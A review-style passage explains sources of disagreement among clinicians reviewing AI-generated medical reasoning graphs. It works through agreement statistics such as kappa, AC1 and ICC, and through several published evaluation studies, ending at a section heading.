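# Disagreement among human experts reviewing AI-generated reasoning graphs: its sources and how to reduce it

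## What reasoning graphs are and how agreement between reviewers is measured

A reasoning graph represents a language model's reasoning, or the causal knowledge in its output on a subject, as concepts (nodes) joined by labelled links (edges). Researchers make these graphs because a model's written reasoning is long and loosely ordered, and a graph breaks it into pieces that a person can check. In medicine, a physician, another clinician or a medical student scores whether the graph is correct and complete.

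Reasoning graphs are usually reviewed by only a few people. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026), one physician checked the edges of 30 graphs. In *MedG–KRP* (Rosenbaum, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), three medical students scored each graph. With so few reviewers, a disagreement between two of them can change what a study concludes about a model. Some of that disagreement is about medicine, some arises because reviewers answer different questions without noticing, and some comes from the formula that turns their scores into a single number.

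### A small diagnostic graph

Suppose a patient is short of breath and a scan shows enlarged lymph nodes in the chest. A model compares two diagnoses, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (progressive lung scarring with no known cause) and sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease that can also scar the lungs). Its reasoning can be drawn as a graph with four nodes and four edges.

| From | Edge label | To |
|---|---|---|
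| Shortness of breath | supports | Pulmonary fibrosis |
| Shortness of breath | supports | Sarcoidosis |
| Enlarged lymph nodes | supports | Sarcoidosis |
| Enlarged lymph nodes | argues against | Pulmonary fibrosis |

Shortness of breath fits both diseases, but the lymph nodes distinguish between them. This example simplifies a case in Patel's study, where a model first put pulmonary fibrosis at 60%, then switched to sarcoidosis at 65% once its reasoning included the lymph nodes and other scan findings.

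Every edge has a direction. Here the edges run from finding to diagnosis, because the finding is evidence for the disease. If the label were "causes", the edges would have to be reversed, since sarcoidosis causes the enlarged lymph nodes. Rosenbaum and colleagues write a graph as a pair G = (V, E), where V is a set of nodes and E is a set of ordered pairs of nodes, so an edge from A to B differs from an edge from B to A.

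Edge labels vary between studies. Every edge in Rosenbaum and colleagues' graphs means "cause", while Patel's labels include support, opposition and revision. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) labels the links between reasoning steps as inference, background knowledge, observation, meta-reflection or repetition, and gives each a strength. Reviewers can interpret even a plain label differently. Two physicians who agree about the patient may disagree about whether "shortness of breath supports sarcoidosis". One may accept the link because the symptom is consistent with the disease, while the other may reject it because the symptom is just as common in the rival diagnosis and so does not help distinguish the two.

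### Graphs from written reasoning and graphs from medical knowledge

Researchers obtain these graphs in two ways. An extracted graph is made from a text. Patel instructed GPT-5.4 to turn each of 750 diagnostic explanations, written by five models, into a graph that recorded only the relationships the explanation stated. Such a graph shows the reasoning a model expressed, which may differ from the computation that produced the answer. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, make the same distinction and treat the graph as an output to be diagnosed, whether the model wrote it along with its answer or someone constructed it afterwards.

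Extraction adds its own errors. When GPT-5.4 processed the same explanation twice, the two graphs scored 0.825 on Patel's similarity measure, where 1 means identical. When a different model did the second extraction, the score fell to 0.593. Graphs with randomly shuffled labels scored 0.466, so the gap between two competent extractors is sizable. An odd edge may therefore come from the model that reasoned or from the model that drew the graph.

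An elicited graph is built from a model's answers to questions, without a source text. Rosenbaum and colleagues began with a single disease and asked a model for up to three concepts that cause it and up to three that it causes. They repeated this for each new concept. After they stopped expanding the graph, they asked, for every ordered pair of concepts, whether the first directly causes the second. The resulting graph shows the model's answers about a disease in general, not about a particular patient.

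### Three things a reviewer may have to judge

The difference in origin matters because "is this edge correct?" can mean at least two things, and a reviewer may also have to judge what is missing.

Faithfulness to the text is the narrower test, because it checks only whether an edge matches its source. If the model had written that enlarged lymph nodes point towards pulmonary fibrosis, an extracted graph with that edge would be faithful but medically poor. Patel's check tested faithfulness and found that 1,754 of 1,783 edges (98.4%) matched the explanation they came from. It did not assess whether the explanations were medically sound. *ChronoMedKG* (2026), which presents a graph of when diseases begin and progress, reports a check in which three language models judged whether quoted passages supported the stated age of onset. It describes this as "a text-grounding check", separate from any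 re-validation of the biology.

Reviewers need outside knowledge to judge whether a medical claim is true. For *GraphDx* (2026), medical professionals sorted 243 links between diseases and their features into 186 correct, 37 plausible and 20 incorrect, where "plausible" meant reasonable but vague or dependent on context. The graph is 76.5% valid if only the correct links count, and 91.8% valid if the plausible ones count too. *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* (2026) had two clinicians rate 50 edges from 1 to 5, and the midpoint of its scale also combined two different judgments, "not sure" and "depends on context". A lung specialist who has often seen enlarged nodes in patients with fibrosis may be sure that the fourth edge in the small graph holds only sometimes.

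Completeness is the hardest of the three to define, because the reviewer has to decide what a complete graph would contain. Patel compared each graph with its text and found that the graphs captured 94.8% of the reasoning relationships stated there. For Rosenbaum and colleagues, a complete graph covers every concept needed for a proper understanding of the disease, so each student had to compare the graph with their own idea of a complete one. Looking for omissions is also slow. *MEDAKA* (2025), which built a graph from medicine leaflets, had people judge 3,549 extracted links but searched for missing ones in only ten leaflets because of cost.

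Listing every possible edge in advance makes omissions visible, because reviewers must judge absent edges as well as present ones. Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, used a psychological model of post-traumatic stress disorder with five components, which allow 5 × 4 = 20 directed edges. Two clinical raters marked each of the 20 as present or absent in AI-written case descriptions. The method does not scale, though, because the number of possible edges grows quickly with the number of nodes. Patel's graphs average 47 nodes, and a graph of that size allows 2,162 directed edges.

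### One score for the graph or a verdict on each edge

Rosenbaum and colleagues asked for two scores per graph, one for accuracy and one for comprehensiveness, each from 1 to 4. The accuracy score had to cover all the concepts, relationships and causal pathways they implied. A 3 means "mostly accurate" and a 2 means "inaccurate", so a graph with a quarter of its edges wrong doesn't clearly fit either. Two students who agreed about every edge could still give different scores because one judged the errors more severely. Matching scores can also be coincidental, since two students could both give a 3 while objecting to different edges.

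Having reviewers judge each edge shows where they disagree, but it takes more work. Patel's 30 graphs had about 59 edges each, and the 150 texts in the edge study by Oren and colleagues required 3,000 judgements from each rater.

Judging edges one at a time also misses problems that are visible only in the whole graph. Liu and colleagues accept an edge only if it represents an immediate dependency, so an edge that skips an intermediate step counts as an error. Suppose a graph has edges from kidney failure to high potassium, from high potassium to an abnormal heart rhythm, and directly from kidney failure to the abnormal rhythm. A reviewer who sees only the last edge will probably accept it, but one who sees the whole graph may call it a shortcut. The percentage of correct edges also gives every error the same weight, although a wrong edge where several chains of reasoning meet can spoil the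 final answer and one at the margin may do no harm.

### Raw agreement, kappa and AC1

When two reviewers score the same items, the simplest measure of their agreement is raw agreement, the share of items to which they gave the same score. An item is anything that receives one score, such as a whole graph, an edge, a reasoning step or an answer. Raw agreement does not measure whether the scores are correct. Oren and colleagues found that their language-model judges agreed closely on the quality of clinical texts almost regardless of content, and concluded that agreement alone is not evidence of faithfulness.

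The standard complaint against raw agreement, which Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, repeat, is that it ignores luck. Two reviewers who accept or reject edges by tossing a coin will agree on half of them. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both subtract an allowance for chance, and they share one formula:

coefficient = (A − C) / (1 − C)

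Here A is raw agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than the chance allowance. The two coefficients part company over C. Let a be the share of edges that the first reviewer accepts, b the share that the second accepts, and m the average of the two. Then:

for kappa, C = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

for AC1, C = 2m(1 − m)

Kappa's allowance for chance agreement is the agreement expected if each reviewer accepted edges at random at their actual acceptance rate. It comes close to 1 when both reviewers accept nearly everything. AC1's allowance peaks at one half, when reviewers accept half the edges, and shrinks towards zero as they near full acceptance. The rationale is that reviewers who place almost everything in one category are mostly not guessing. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in 2008, and AgreeStat's *Constructing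 Agreement Coefficients* presents it as a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa.

### One hundred edges

A small example shows the paradox. Two reviewers judge 100 edges. They both accept 90, each rejects 5 that the other accepts, and they both reject none.

Raw agreement is 90%, so A = 0.90. Each reviewer accepts 95 edges, so a, b and m are all 0.95. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. This is slightly higher than the observed agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which suggests agreement worse than chance. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89, which suggests close to excellent agreement for the same hundred pairs of verdicts.

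Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) worked through 14 cases in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, including exactly this one. Two of the others are useful comparisons.

| Both accept | Only one accepts | Both reject | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 85 | 10 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 15 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The top two rows differ only in five edges, which both reviewers accept in the first row and reject in the second. Raw agreement stays the same, AC1 barely changes, and kappa rises by 0.5. In the bottom row, where accepted and rejected edges are about equally common, the two coefficients coincide, and kappa is at its highest although raw agreement is at its lowest.

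The lopsided rows are the realistic ones for medical graphs. Patel found 98.4% of edges correct, and the human reviewers in *MEDAKA* found 96.6%. If a second physician had checked Patel's 1,783 edges, kappa would have depended almost entirely on how that physician judged the 29 edges Patel rejected and on any further rejections. The problem starts well before such extremes. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* puts the threshold at about 60% of items in one category.

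Published results show the same collapse in kappa. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two reviewers checked the output of a pipeline that uses social media comments to track harms from AI. They judged most items correct, and on some subsets kappa was 0.000 while raw agreement and AC1 stayed high. Kappa is exactly zero when one reviewer accepts every item and the other rejects some, because the agreement expected by chance then equals the raw agreement. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court rulings, reports a kappa of −0.11 for one quality score, although the two reviewers gave the same rating 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point.

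Kappa can detect a failure that AC1 misses. In the example, the two reviewers rejected ten edges between them but never the same one. If the purpose of the review is to find the bad edges, that is a serious failure, and a kappa near zero is a fair measure of it. If both reviewers had instead accepted 95% of edges at random without reading them, their raw agreement would be about 0.905 and kappa would be 0, but AC1 would be about 0.90, slightly higher than for the reviewers who actually reviewed the edges. When most edges are correct, a high AC1 therefore does not show that reviewers can tell a good edge from a bad one.

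Shankar and Bangdiwala recall an older proposal by Cicchetti and Feinstein to report agreement on acceptances and agreement on rejections separately, which deals with this better than any single coefficient. Agreement on acceptances is twice the number of edges both reviewers accepted, divided by the total number of acceptances from both reviewers. Agreement on rejections is calculated the same way. For the hundred edges, agreement on acceptances is 180/190, about 95%, and agreement on rejections is 0/10. Readers can see what happened from these two figures or from the four counts behind them.

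AC1 can be high or low, even within one paper. *Think Like a Doctor* (Won, Kook and Jo, 2026) reports an AC1 of 0.98 for three reviewers who checked a simulated patient's replies against its medical record and found contradictions in only 0.75% of them. The AC1 was 0.06 when three physicians chose which of two simulated replies sounded more like a real patient.

### More reviewers and longer scales

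Cohen's kappa compares two reviewers, while Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of reviewers and with missing scores. On ordered scales, alpha can also treat a 3 against a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 4. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the scores were shuffled among the items. When nearly all scores are alike, shuffling also produces little disagreement, so alpha falls for the same reason as kappa. On the hundred edges, alpha is also about −0.05.

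In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two reviewers scored AI-written fact-checks on a longer scale, from 0 to 10. Their scores, averaged over three models, differed by 0.84 points on average. Across six qualities, alpha ranged from −0.043 to 0.419, while AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales, ranged from 0.653 to 0.877 on the same scores.

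The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between items. It can be calculated for one reviewer or for the average of several. Suppose one reviewer scores three graphs 2, 3 and 4, and a stricter colleague scores them 1, 2 and 3. Their raw agreement is zero because they never give the same score, but an ICC that measures only consistency is a perfect 1 because their scores always differ by the same amount. An ICC that measures absolute agreement is 0.67 for a single reviewer and 0.80 for the average of the two, because averaging reduces the effect of each reviewer's quirks. Readers therefore need to know which version a paper used to interpret a result such as "ICC = 0.80". A real study also needs more than three graphs, and Geijer and colleagues pass on the advice to use at least 30 varied items and three reviewers. The ICC has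 a weakness similar to kappa's, in that it can be low when the graphs are all about equally good, because there is little real variation to detect.

### Why the coefficients do not form one ranking

Many papers describe their coefficient using the bands that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch themselves acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary. Applying the bands to AC1 adds another problem, because the same ratings can get a different label depending on the coefficient. In a psychiatric example from *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing one personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial").

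Geijer and colleagues say that the kappa bands are inappropriate for AC1, and that kappas from different studies can be compared only in broad terms, because each kappa depends on how common each category was in its sample. In the second row of the table above, the same hundred edges give a kappa of 0.44 and an AC1 of 0.88. So if one team reported that kappa for its edge reviewers and another team reported that AC1, readers couldn't tell from the two figures which team's reviewers agreed more.

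## Studies in which reviewers scored graphs and their links

Papers report different agreement coefficients, but readers can calculate any of them from the individual scores. Rosenbaum and colleagues published every score their medical students gave. Their tables show how far the students agreed and how much the disagreement affected the ranking of the models.

### Sixty whole graphs

GPT-4, Llama3-70b and PalmyraMed-70b (a version of Llama trained further for medical use) each generated causal graphs for the same 20 conditions, from asthma to Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease. The 60 graphs had 79 edges on average, and three students scored each one out of 4 for accuracy and comprehensiveness.

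Rosenbaum and colleagues also compared the graphs with BIOS, a large database of linked biomedical concepts. Precision in the table below is the share of a graph's edges whose two concepts BIOS also connects, directly or through at most five other concepts. Recall is the number of these matching edges divided by the number of BIOS links that touch the graph's concepts.

| Model | Accuracy (students) | Comprehensiveness (students) | Precision (BIOS) | Recall (BIOS) |
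|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.37 | 3.23 | 0.163 | 0.011 |
| Llama3-70b | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.201 | 0.012 |
| PalmyraMed-70b | 3.13 | 2.97 | 0.243 | 0.033 |

The two methods rank the models in opposite orders. GPT-4 did best with the students and worst against the database, and PalmyraMed did the reverse.

Both rankings could be right, because the methods test different things. The database comparison favours a model that uses the database's vocabulary. If a concept had no counterpart in BIOS, all its links counted as misses. Rosenbaum and colleagues also suspect that PalmyraMed learned from sources similar to those behind BIOS. The comparison ignores the direction of a link and accepts many kinds of link besides causes. The students, by contrast, complained that PalmyraMed confused direct with indirect causes, listed risk factors as causes and used its own name as a node. PalmyraMed's threefold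 lead in recall comes almost entirely from its heart attack graph, which had a recall of 0.393. Without that condition, the averages are 0.014 for PalmyraMed and 0.011 for GPT-4.

The students' ranking is fragile too. These are the average accuracy scores in each reviewer's column:

| | GPT-4 | Llama3-70b | PalmyraMed-70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 3.55 | 3.15 | 3.30 |
| Reviewer 2 | 3.15 | 3.40 | 3.10 |
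| Reviewer 3 | 3.40 | 3.30 | 3.00 |

Only Reviewer 3's scores reproduce the published order of the models. Llama3 would have ranked as the most accurate model on Reviewer 2's scores alone, and PalmyraMed would have beaten the general model it was built from on Reviewer 1's alone.

GPT-4 led Llama3 in accuracy by a total of five points across 60 scores. On a paired t-test across the 20 conditions, two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 45% of the time. Rosenbaum and colleagues describe GPT-4's result for comprehensiveness as "a significantly stronger performance", but on the same test, equally good models would show a gap at least as large as that one about 16% of the time.

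Across all pairs of students, raw agreement was 47% on accuracy and 31% on comprehensiveness. Shuffling the scores at random among the graphs would give agreement of 41% and 33%. The ICC for a single reviewer was 0.16 for accuracy and slightly below zero for comprehensiveness, so one student's comprehensiveness score was almost useless for predicting another's score for the same graph. Rosenbaum and colleagues list "high variance in reviewer opinions" among the study's limitations.

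Some of this may come from a lack of real variation, since 160 of the 180 accuracy scores were a 3 or a 4. But that can't explain the widest splits. PalmyraMed's graph of esophageal achalasia, a swallowing disorder, got a 4 for accuracy from one student ("completely accurate"), a 1 from another ("completely inaccurate") and a 3 from the third. Four graphs received both a 1 and a 4 for comprehensiveness.

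Even when the students agreed, their scores may be unreliable. The 172 edges in PalmyraMed's graph of liver cancer formed more than a million loops, in which a chain of causes leads back to its starting point, but two of the three students gave the graph full marks for accuracy. Some diseases do involve such loops, but it's hard to believe that anyone who checked each edge would have found nothing wrong. A single score for a whole graph doesn't show how much of it the reviewer examined.

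### One physician and 1,783 edges

Patel, a physician, removed that doubt by checking each edge separately in 30 extracted graphs. The graphs used five types of node: clinical features, diagnoses, summary descriptions such as "acute-onset", features that distinguish between diagnoses, and references to evidence. Three of the seven edge types marked evidence for a diagnosis, evidence against it and evidence that distinguished between diagnoses. A fourth marked a finding that triggered a reconsideration, and the other three recorded whether the model then promoted, demoted or kept a diagnosis. A reviewer therefore had to judge both whether the text stated a link and whether the label fitted.

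Patel rejected 29 of the 1,783 edges, or 1.6%. How close that is to the true error rate depends on how reliably Patel spotted errors. Let e be the true share of wrong edges, s the share of wrong edges that the reviewer catches, and f the share of good edges that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then:

share rejected = s × e + f × (1 − e)

If Patel caught every wrong edge and rejected no good ones, e is 1.6%. If Patel missed half the wrong edges and rejected no good ones, there were 58 wrong edges and e is about 3.3%. If Patel caught every wrong edge but also rejected 1% of the good ones, the same 29 rejections would mean e is 0.6%. One reviewer's verdicts give a single equation for e, the share of wrong edges missed and the share of good edges rejected, so checking more edges doesn't help separate the three.

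A second reviewer would help, because the overlap between two reviewers' rejections can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose another physician also rejected 29 edges, including 15 that Patel rejected. Each physician then caught about half of the other's rejections, which suggests that each caught about half of all the wrong edges. The estimated total is roughly 29 × 29 / 15, or 56. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that neither physician rejects good edges and that they miss errors independently. Physicians with similar training probably overlook some of the same errors, so 56 would be too low.

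Patel also designed the labels and the extraction instructions, so the check shows that the edges fit the text as Patel understands it. Another physician might apply a label such as "argues against" more strictly. Completeness averaged 94.8%, with a low of 78% for one graph, but this figure also depends on Patel's reading. Patel first had to identify the relationships in each explanation, and any that Patel overlooked are missing from the calculation.

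The extraction model was much less consistent than it appears from these percentages. The similarity scores, 0.825 for repeated extraction by one model and 0.593 for extraction by two models, are also inflated, because about 89% of the score comes from the general form of the graphs, such as their mix of edge types. When Patel calculated similarity from clinical content alone (the findings, diagnoses and descriptions that two graphs share), the scores fell to 0.43 for one model and 0.125 for two. The samples were small (10 and 20 texts), and some of the mismatch is probably due to different wording for the same finding.

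A model can have high precision but low repeatability, because it can pick out different true statements each time. Two physicians who reviewed different extractions of the same explanation would be judging largely different edges. They could reach different verdicts on the model's reasoning without disagreeing about any edge they had both seen.

### Two people judging the same edges

Oren and colleagues had two clinicians judge the same links in 150 AI-written descriptions of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. Over the 3,000 pairs of judgments, AC1, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.63. With two categories, AC1's estimate of chance agreement can't exceed 50%, so the clinicians agreed on at most 82% of the links and disagreed on at least 550. They also rated how prominent each link was on a scale from 0 to 1, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater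 was 0.67.

Unusually, this study has something close to an answer key, because for a third of the texts the writing model received a graph of the links to include. For another third it received the imaginary patient's questionnaire answers but no graph, and for the rest only demographic details such as age and type of trauma. The clinicians didn't know what the model had received for each text.

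Oren and colleagues compared each clinician's judgments with the intended graph, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. On the texts written from a graph, one clinician scored 0.41 and the other 0.32. On the other texts, both scored close to zero, as expected. The clinicians' scores on the first group may be modest because they misread some links. The model may also have failed to express some links clearly, since it does not always write what it is told to.

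In a related exercise, two general-practice residents read 330 texts of the same three kinds and marked which of the five components of the disorder were present. One component was "maladaptive strategies", habits such as avoidance that keep the disorder going. AC1 for that component was 0.95 on texts written from a graph, 0.54 on texts written from questionnaire answers and 0.36 on texts written from demographic details. The same residents used the same form throughout, but the texts differed in how clearly they described the component, so some disagreement that seems to be the reviewers' fault comes from the material they review.

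Disagreement can also come from a gap in the instructions. In *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026), a language model drew graphs of the events leading up to a patient's hospital discharge, and annotators decided whether to keep or delete each edge. Two annotators independently reviewed the same graph in eight cases. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11 and AC1 was 0.78, a common difference when most edges are good. The annotators matched 90% of each other's decisions to keep an edge but only 20% of decisions to delete one.

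These figures imply a sample of 45 edges. Both annotators kept 36 and both deleted one, and they split on the other eight. Seven of the eight splits were over whether an event before discharge determines when the patient can leave or merely happens first. If the annotators had settled that in advance and then agreed on all seven, raw agreement would have risen from 82% to 98%. The eight splits are closer to two disagreements, one of which came up seven times. Counting edges as independent therefore makes a sample like this look larger than it is.

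The same uncertainty about what counts as a cause appears in the other studies of causal graphs. The students who reviewed PalmyraMed's graphs objected to risk factors presented as causes. Oren and colleagues found that a language model used as a reviewer tended to report a link from "triggers" to "sense of threat" in any text that mentioned both. It found every such link in the specification given to the writing model, but more than half of the links it reported were not in that specification. A reviewer who accepts "A comes before B" or "A and B occur together" as a causal link will disagree repeatedly with one who doesn't, even if they have the same medical knowledge.

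### How to count a plausible edge

A middle category lets reviewers record doubt instead of having to accept or reject a link, but whoever reports the results must then decide how to count it. For *GraphDx*, counting the "plausible" links as valid raises validity from 76.5% to 91.8%. This difference of 15 percentage points is about three times the margin of error from sampling 243 links (roughly ±5 points).

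The boundary between "plausible" and "incorrect" is also uncertain. Most links the medical professionals called incorrect were overgeneralisations, such as a common symptom tied to a specific rare disease. But "plausible" also covered vague links, so a lenient reviewer could easily put some overgeneralisations there. The published counts combine all the verdicts, so they don't show whether two professionals would separate the two categories in the same way.

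Middle categories don't always matter this much. When reviewers checked links for *MEDAKA*, they called only 2.5% "partially correct", so counting those as correct would raise the result only from 96.6% to 99.1%. One likely reason is that those links came from medicine leaflets, whereas a language model supplied the links for *GraphDx* from its general medical knowledge. Whether a leaflet contains a statement is a yes-or-no question, but a general statement about a disease can be true of some patients and false of others.

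*MedKGent* (2025), which describes a system that builds medical graphs from research abstracts, used a rating scale with no middle category. Two annotators with doctoral-level training scored links as correct, likely correct, likely incorrect or incorrect, and the top two levels counted as valid. This scale makes reviewers commit to one side. If one annotator chooses "correct" and the other "likely correct", they disagree on the four-level scale but agree that the link is valid, so their kappa can be quite different depending on whether the analyst uses all four levels or only the valid/invalid split.

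Averages can hide disagreement altogether. *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* reports an overall mean of 4.84 out of 5 for 50 edges, with each edge's score averaged from two clinicians' ratings. The clinicians therefore took off only about 16 points across 100 ratings, but the averages don't show whether they agreed on a given edge. An edge with an average of 4 might have two scores of 4, or a 5 from a clinician who was sure and a 3 from one who wasn't.

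More detailed forms can at least separate questions that a single score combines. For *InsightFlow* (2026), a language model turned conversations with mental health patients into causal graphs, and five psychology trainees and practitioners, after training on the rubric, scored each graph on six qualities. These included the proportion of edges that the conversation supported, whether the causal relations fitted the psychological literature, and whether the graph would be useful in treatment. Reviewers could therefore record that a graph was faithful to the conversation but psychologically doubtful.

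The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, an extension of kappa to several reviewers. The standard form doesn't account for the order of the scores, so on a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 counts as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5.

### Neurologists scoring text written from a graph

Clinicians will often see only the text a model writes with a graph's help. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, built graphs of six rare neuromuscular diseases from research abstracts and reference sources. They passed the relevant parts of the graphs to a language model, which wrote answers with citations to clinical questions. Neurologists scored these answers, and answers written without the graphs, from 1 to 5 on verifiability, actionability, precision about timing, safety for non-experts and completeness. They didn't know which answers had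 used the graphs.

Two senior neurologists scored the same 11 answers and largely agreed on how they ranked for verifiability (rank correlation 0.79). They agreed less on timing (0.60), completeness (0.34) and safety (−0.09). Verifiability depends heavily on whether an answer carries citations, which a reader can see at a glance, while safety depends on what a general practitioner might do with the answer. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that senior neurologists have "structurally different mental models" of what a non-specialist can safely do, and that the result is not a measurement problem.

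That explanation is plausible, but 11 answers are too few to establish it. A rough 95% confidence interval for the safety correlation runs from −0.65 to 0.55, so the data are compatible with either moderate agreement or none. The neurologists were not asked to discuss their safety scores with each other, though such a discussion could have tested the explanation directly.

The overall alpha of 0.52 is also hard to interpret, because it pools all five qualities. Both neurologists gave the answers written without the graph much higher scores for timing than for verifiability. When the calculation treats each quality of each answer as a separate item, this shared pattern raises alpha, but it doesn't show that they agreed about which answers were better.

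A third neurologist, in the first year of specialist training, rated the graph-based answers only 0.67 points higher on verifiability, while the senior neurologists rated them 1.65 and 1.30 points higher. Judging by the trainee's notes, one reason may be that the trainee marked answers down for citing facts that specialists already know.

But the trainee also worked under different conditions. To save time, the senior neurologists were given only one answer for each case, while the trainee was given both, in shuffled order. Seeing both answers invites comparison, which could change the scores, so Ahmed and colleagues left the trainee out of the agreement analysis. The same problem affects any comparison of the size of the benefit between the trainee and the senior neurologists, since they differed in both experience and pack.

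One of the senior neurologists had also revised 22 of the 36 case descriptions before scoring began, and scored only the disease pair closest to her expertise. She may have had a clearer idea than her colleague of what a good answer to those cases should contain.

### Which sources of variance the designs can separate

Two reviewers can differ because one is stricter overall (reviewer severity) or because they judge particular items differently (reviewer-by-item variance). A reviewer may also score the same item differently on another day (occasion variance). These differences need different remedies. A constant difference in severity has little effect on a ranking of models if every reviewer scores every model, but disagreement about particular graphs can change the order.

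Separating severity from other sources of disagreement requires several reviewers who score the same items. Rosenbaum and colleagues published tables that allow this if each reviewer column represents the same student throughout, which they don't state. On that assumption, real differences between graphs account for about 16% of the variance in accuracy scores, and differences in severity account for almost none. For comprehensiveness, real differences between graphs account for almost none of the variance, and severity accounts for about 10%, because Reviewer 2 scored half a point lower on average than the others. The large remainder in both cases combines reviewer-by-item variance with occasion variance. Correcting for strict and lenient students would therefore have left most of the disagreement in place.

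Whole-graph scores also can't show where that remainder comes from. The verdicts on individual links in the study by Oren and colleagues can show whether one clinician accepted more links overall and which links the two disagreed on. Because the study used three kinds of text, it also shows how agreement changes with the material, which the other studies do not.

Patel's check had only one reviewer, so it can't separate any of these sources. Comparing the two senior neurologists can in principle separate severity from the other sources, but 11 answers about one pair of diseases give a very imprecise estimate. The trainee's scores can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of the pack.

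In all four studies, each reviewer scored each item only once, so we can't distinguish real disagreement between reviewers from variation in how the same reviewer scores on different occasions. The students who gave the achalasia graph a 4 and a 1 might have given closer scores a week later. Patel had the extraction model process ten explanations twice to measure its consistency, but nobody measured the human reviewers' consistency this way.

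## Studies in which clinicians scored written reasoning

Few researchers have asked clinicians to score the links in a graph. More have asked them to score a model's reasoning as ordinary text, and these studies are the closest substitute because a written step often states a single link. For example, the step "The enlarged lymph nodes make sarcoidosis more likely" would become one link in a graph.

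Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *MedPRMBench* to test models that check medical reasoning step by step. For some of its questions, they made a graph from an explanation by having three language models extract the clinical relations and keeping the links that at least two models found. They then removed shortcut edges and wrote the graph out as a sequence of steps.

### What changes when an edge becomes a sentence

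An error in an early step can reappear in later ones. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the reasoning includes an invented blood test result at step 5, relies on it in steps 8 and 9, and still ends with the correct diagnosis. One reviewer might mark only step 5 as wrong, while another marks all three. In a graph, the invented result would be a single node, and the reviewer would judge each of its edges.

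The text around a step can also affect its score. It can clarify a vague sentence, but sound steps around a weak one can make it look sound too. A sentence can also leave the links between findings and diagnoses implicit. For example, "In light of the scan, sarcoidosis is now the leading diagnosis" doesn't state which finding matters, or whether it counts for sarcoidosis or against pulmonary fibrosis. Two reviewers may score that step differently because they inferred different links.

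Omissions are awkward to mark in both forms. Some errors in the benchmark are missing steps, such as a check of kidney function before a scan that uses contrast dye. Because a missing step can't be marked, the reviewer has to attach the error to one of the remaining steps.

### Agreement on single steps

In *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025), two emergency physicians independently rated how each new finding about a real emergency patient changed the likelihood of a diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A third physician settled disagreements. The ratings serve as an answer key for models and are not scores of AI output. Of the judgments in this section, they most closely resemble edges in a graph, because each has a direction and a strength.

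The two physicians gave exactly the same rating 52.6% of the time. Mehandru and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.766, but it is for the final diagnosis, not for these ratings.

Both figures can be true at once. Suppose one physician rates the enlarged lymph nodes +2 for sarcoidosis and −1 for pulmonary fibrosis, and another rates them +1 and −2. They match on neither rating, yet both put sarcoidosis first. If they were reviewing a graph whose only labels were "supports" and "argues against", they would agree on both edges. The published figure doesn't separate differences in strength from differences in direction, so it is unclear how much of the real disagreement these simpler labels would remove. Some would probably remain. For example, one physician dismissed a fast heartbeat in a note as a nonspecific sign that could also come from fever or dehydration, but a colleague could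 reasonably count it as weak support.

Zheng and colleagues measured agreement on steps that were either right or wrong. They had language models insert errors into 1,000 chains of reasoning written by experts, for example by changing a number or reversing the order of events. Two physicians from a pool of 86 independently reviewed each altered chain. They agreed on 84.7% of the 5,763 steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.691.

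That is good agreement by the standards of this field, but the study's design made agreement easier. The physicians saw the original chain next to the altered one, along with the system's proposed labels. Any label a physician accepted became that physician's verdict, so two physicians who accepted every label without reading anything would have agreed perfectly.

The inserted errors also raised kappa. The two published figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, so the physicians marked close to half of all steps as wrong. Patel, by contrast, rejected 1.6% of edges. A simple model reproduces both published figures if 45% of steps are wrong and each physician misjudges 8.3% of steps, independently of the other and at the same rate for right and wrong steps. If only 1.6% of steps were wrong, the same physicians would still agree on 84.7% of all steps, but kappa would be about 0.13.

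### From locating a lesion to summing up a case

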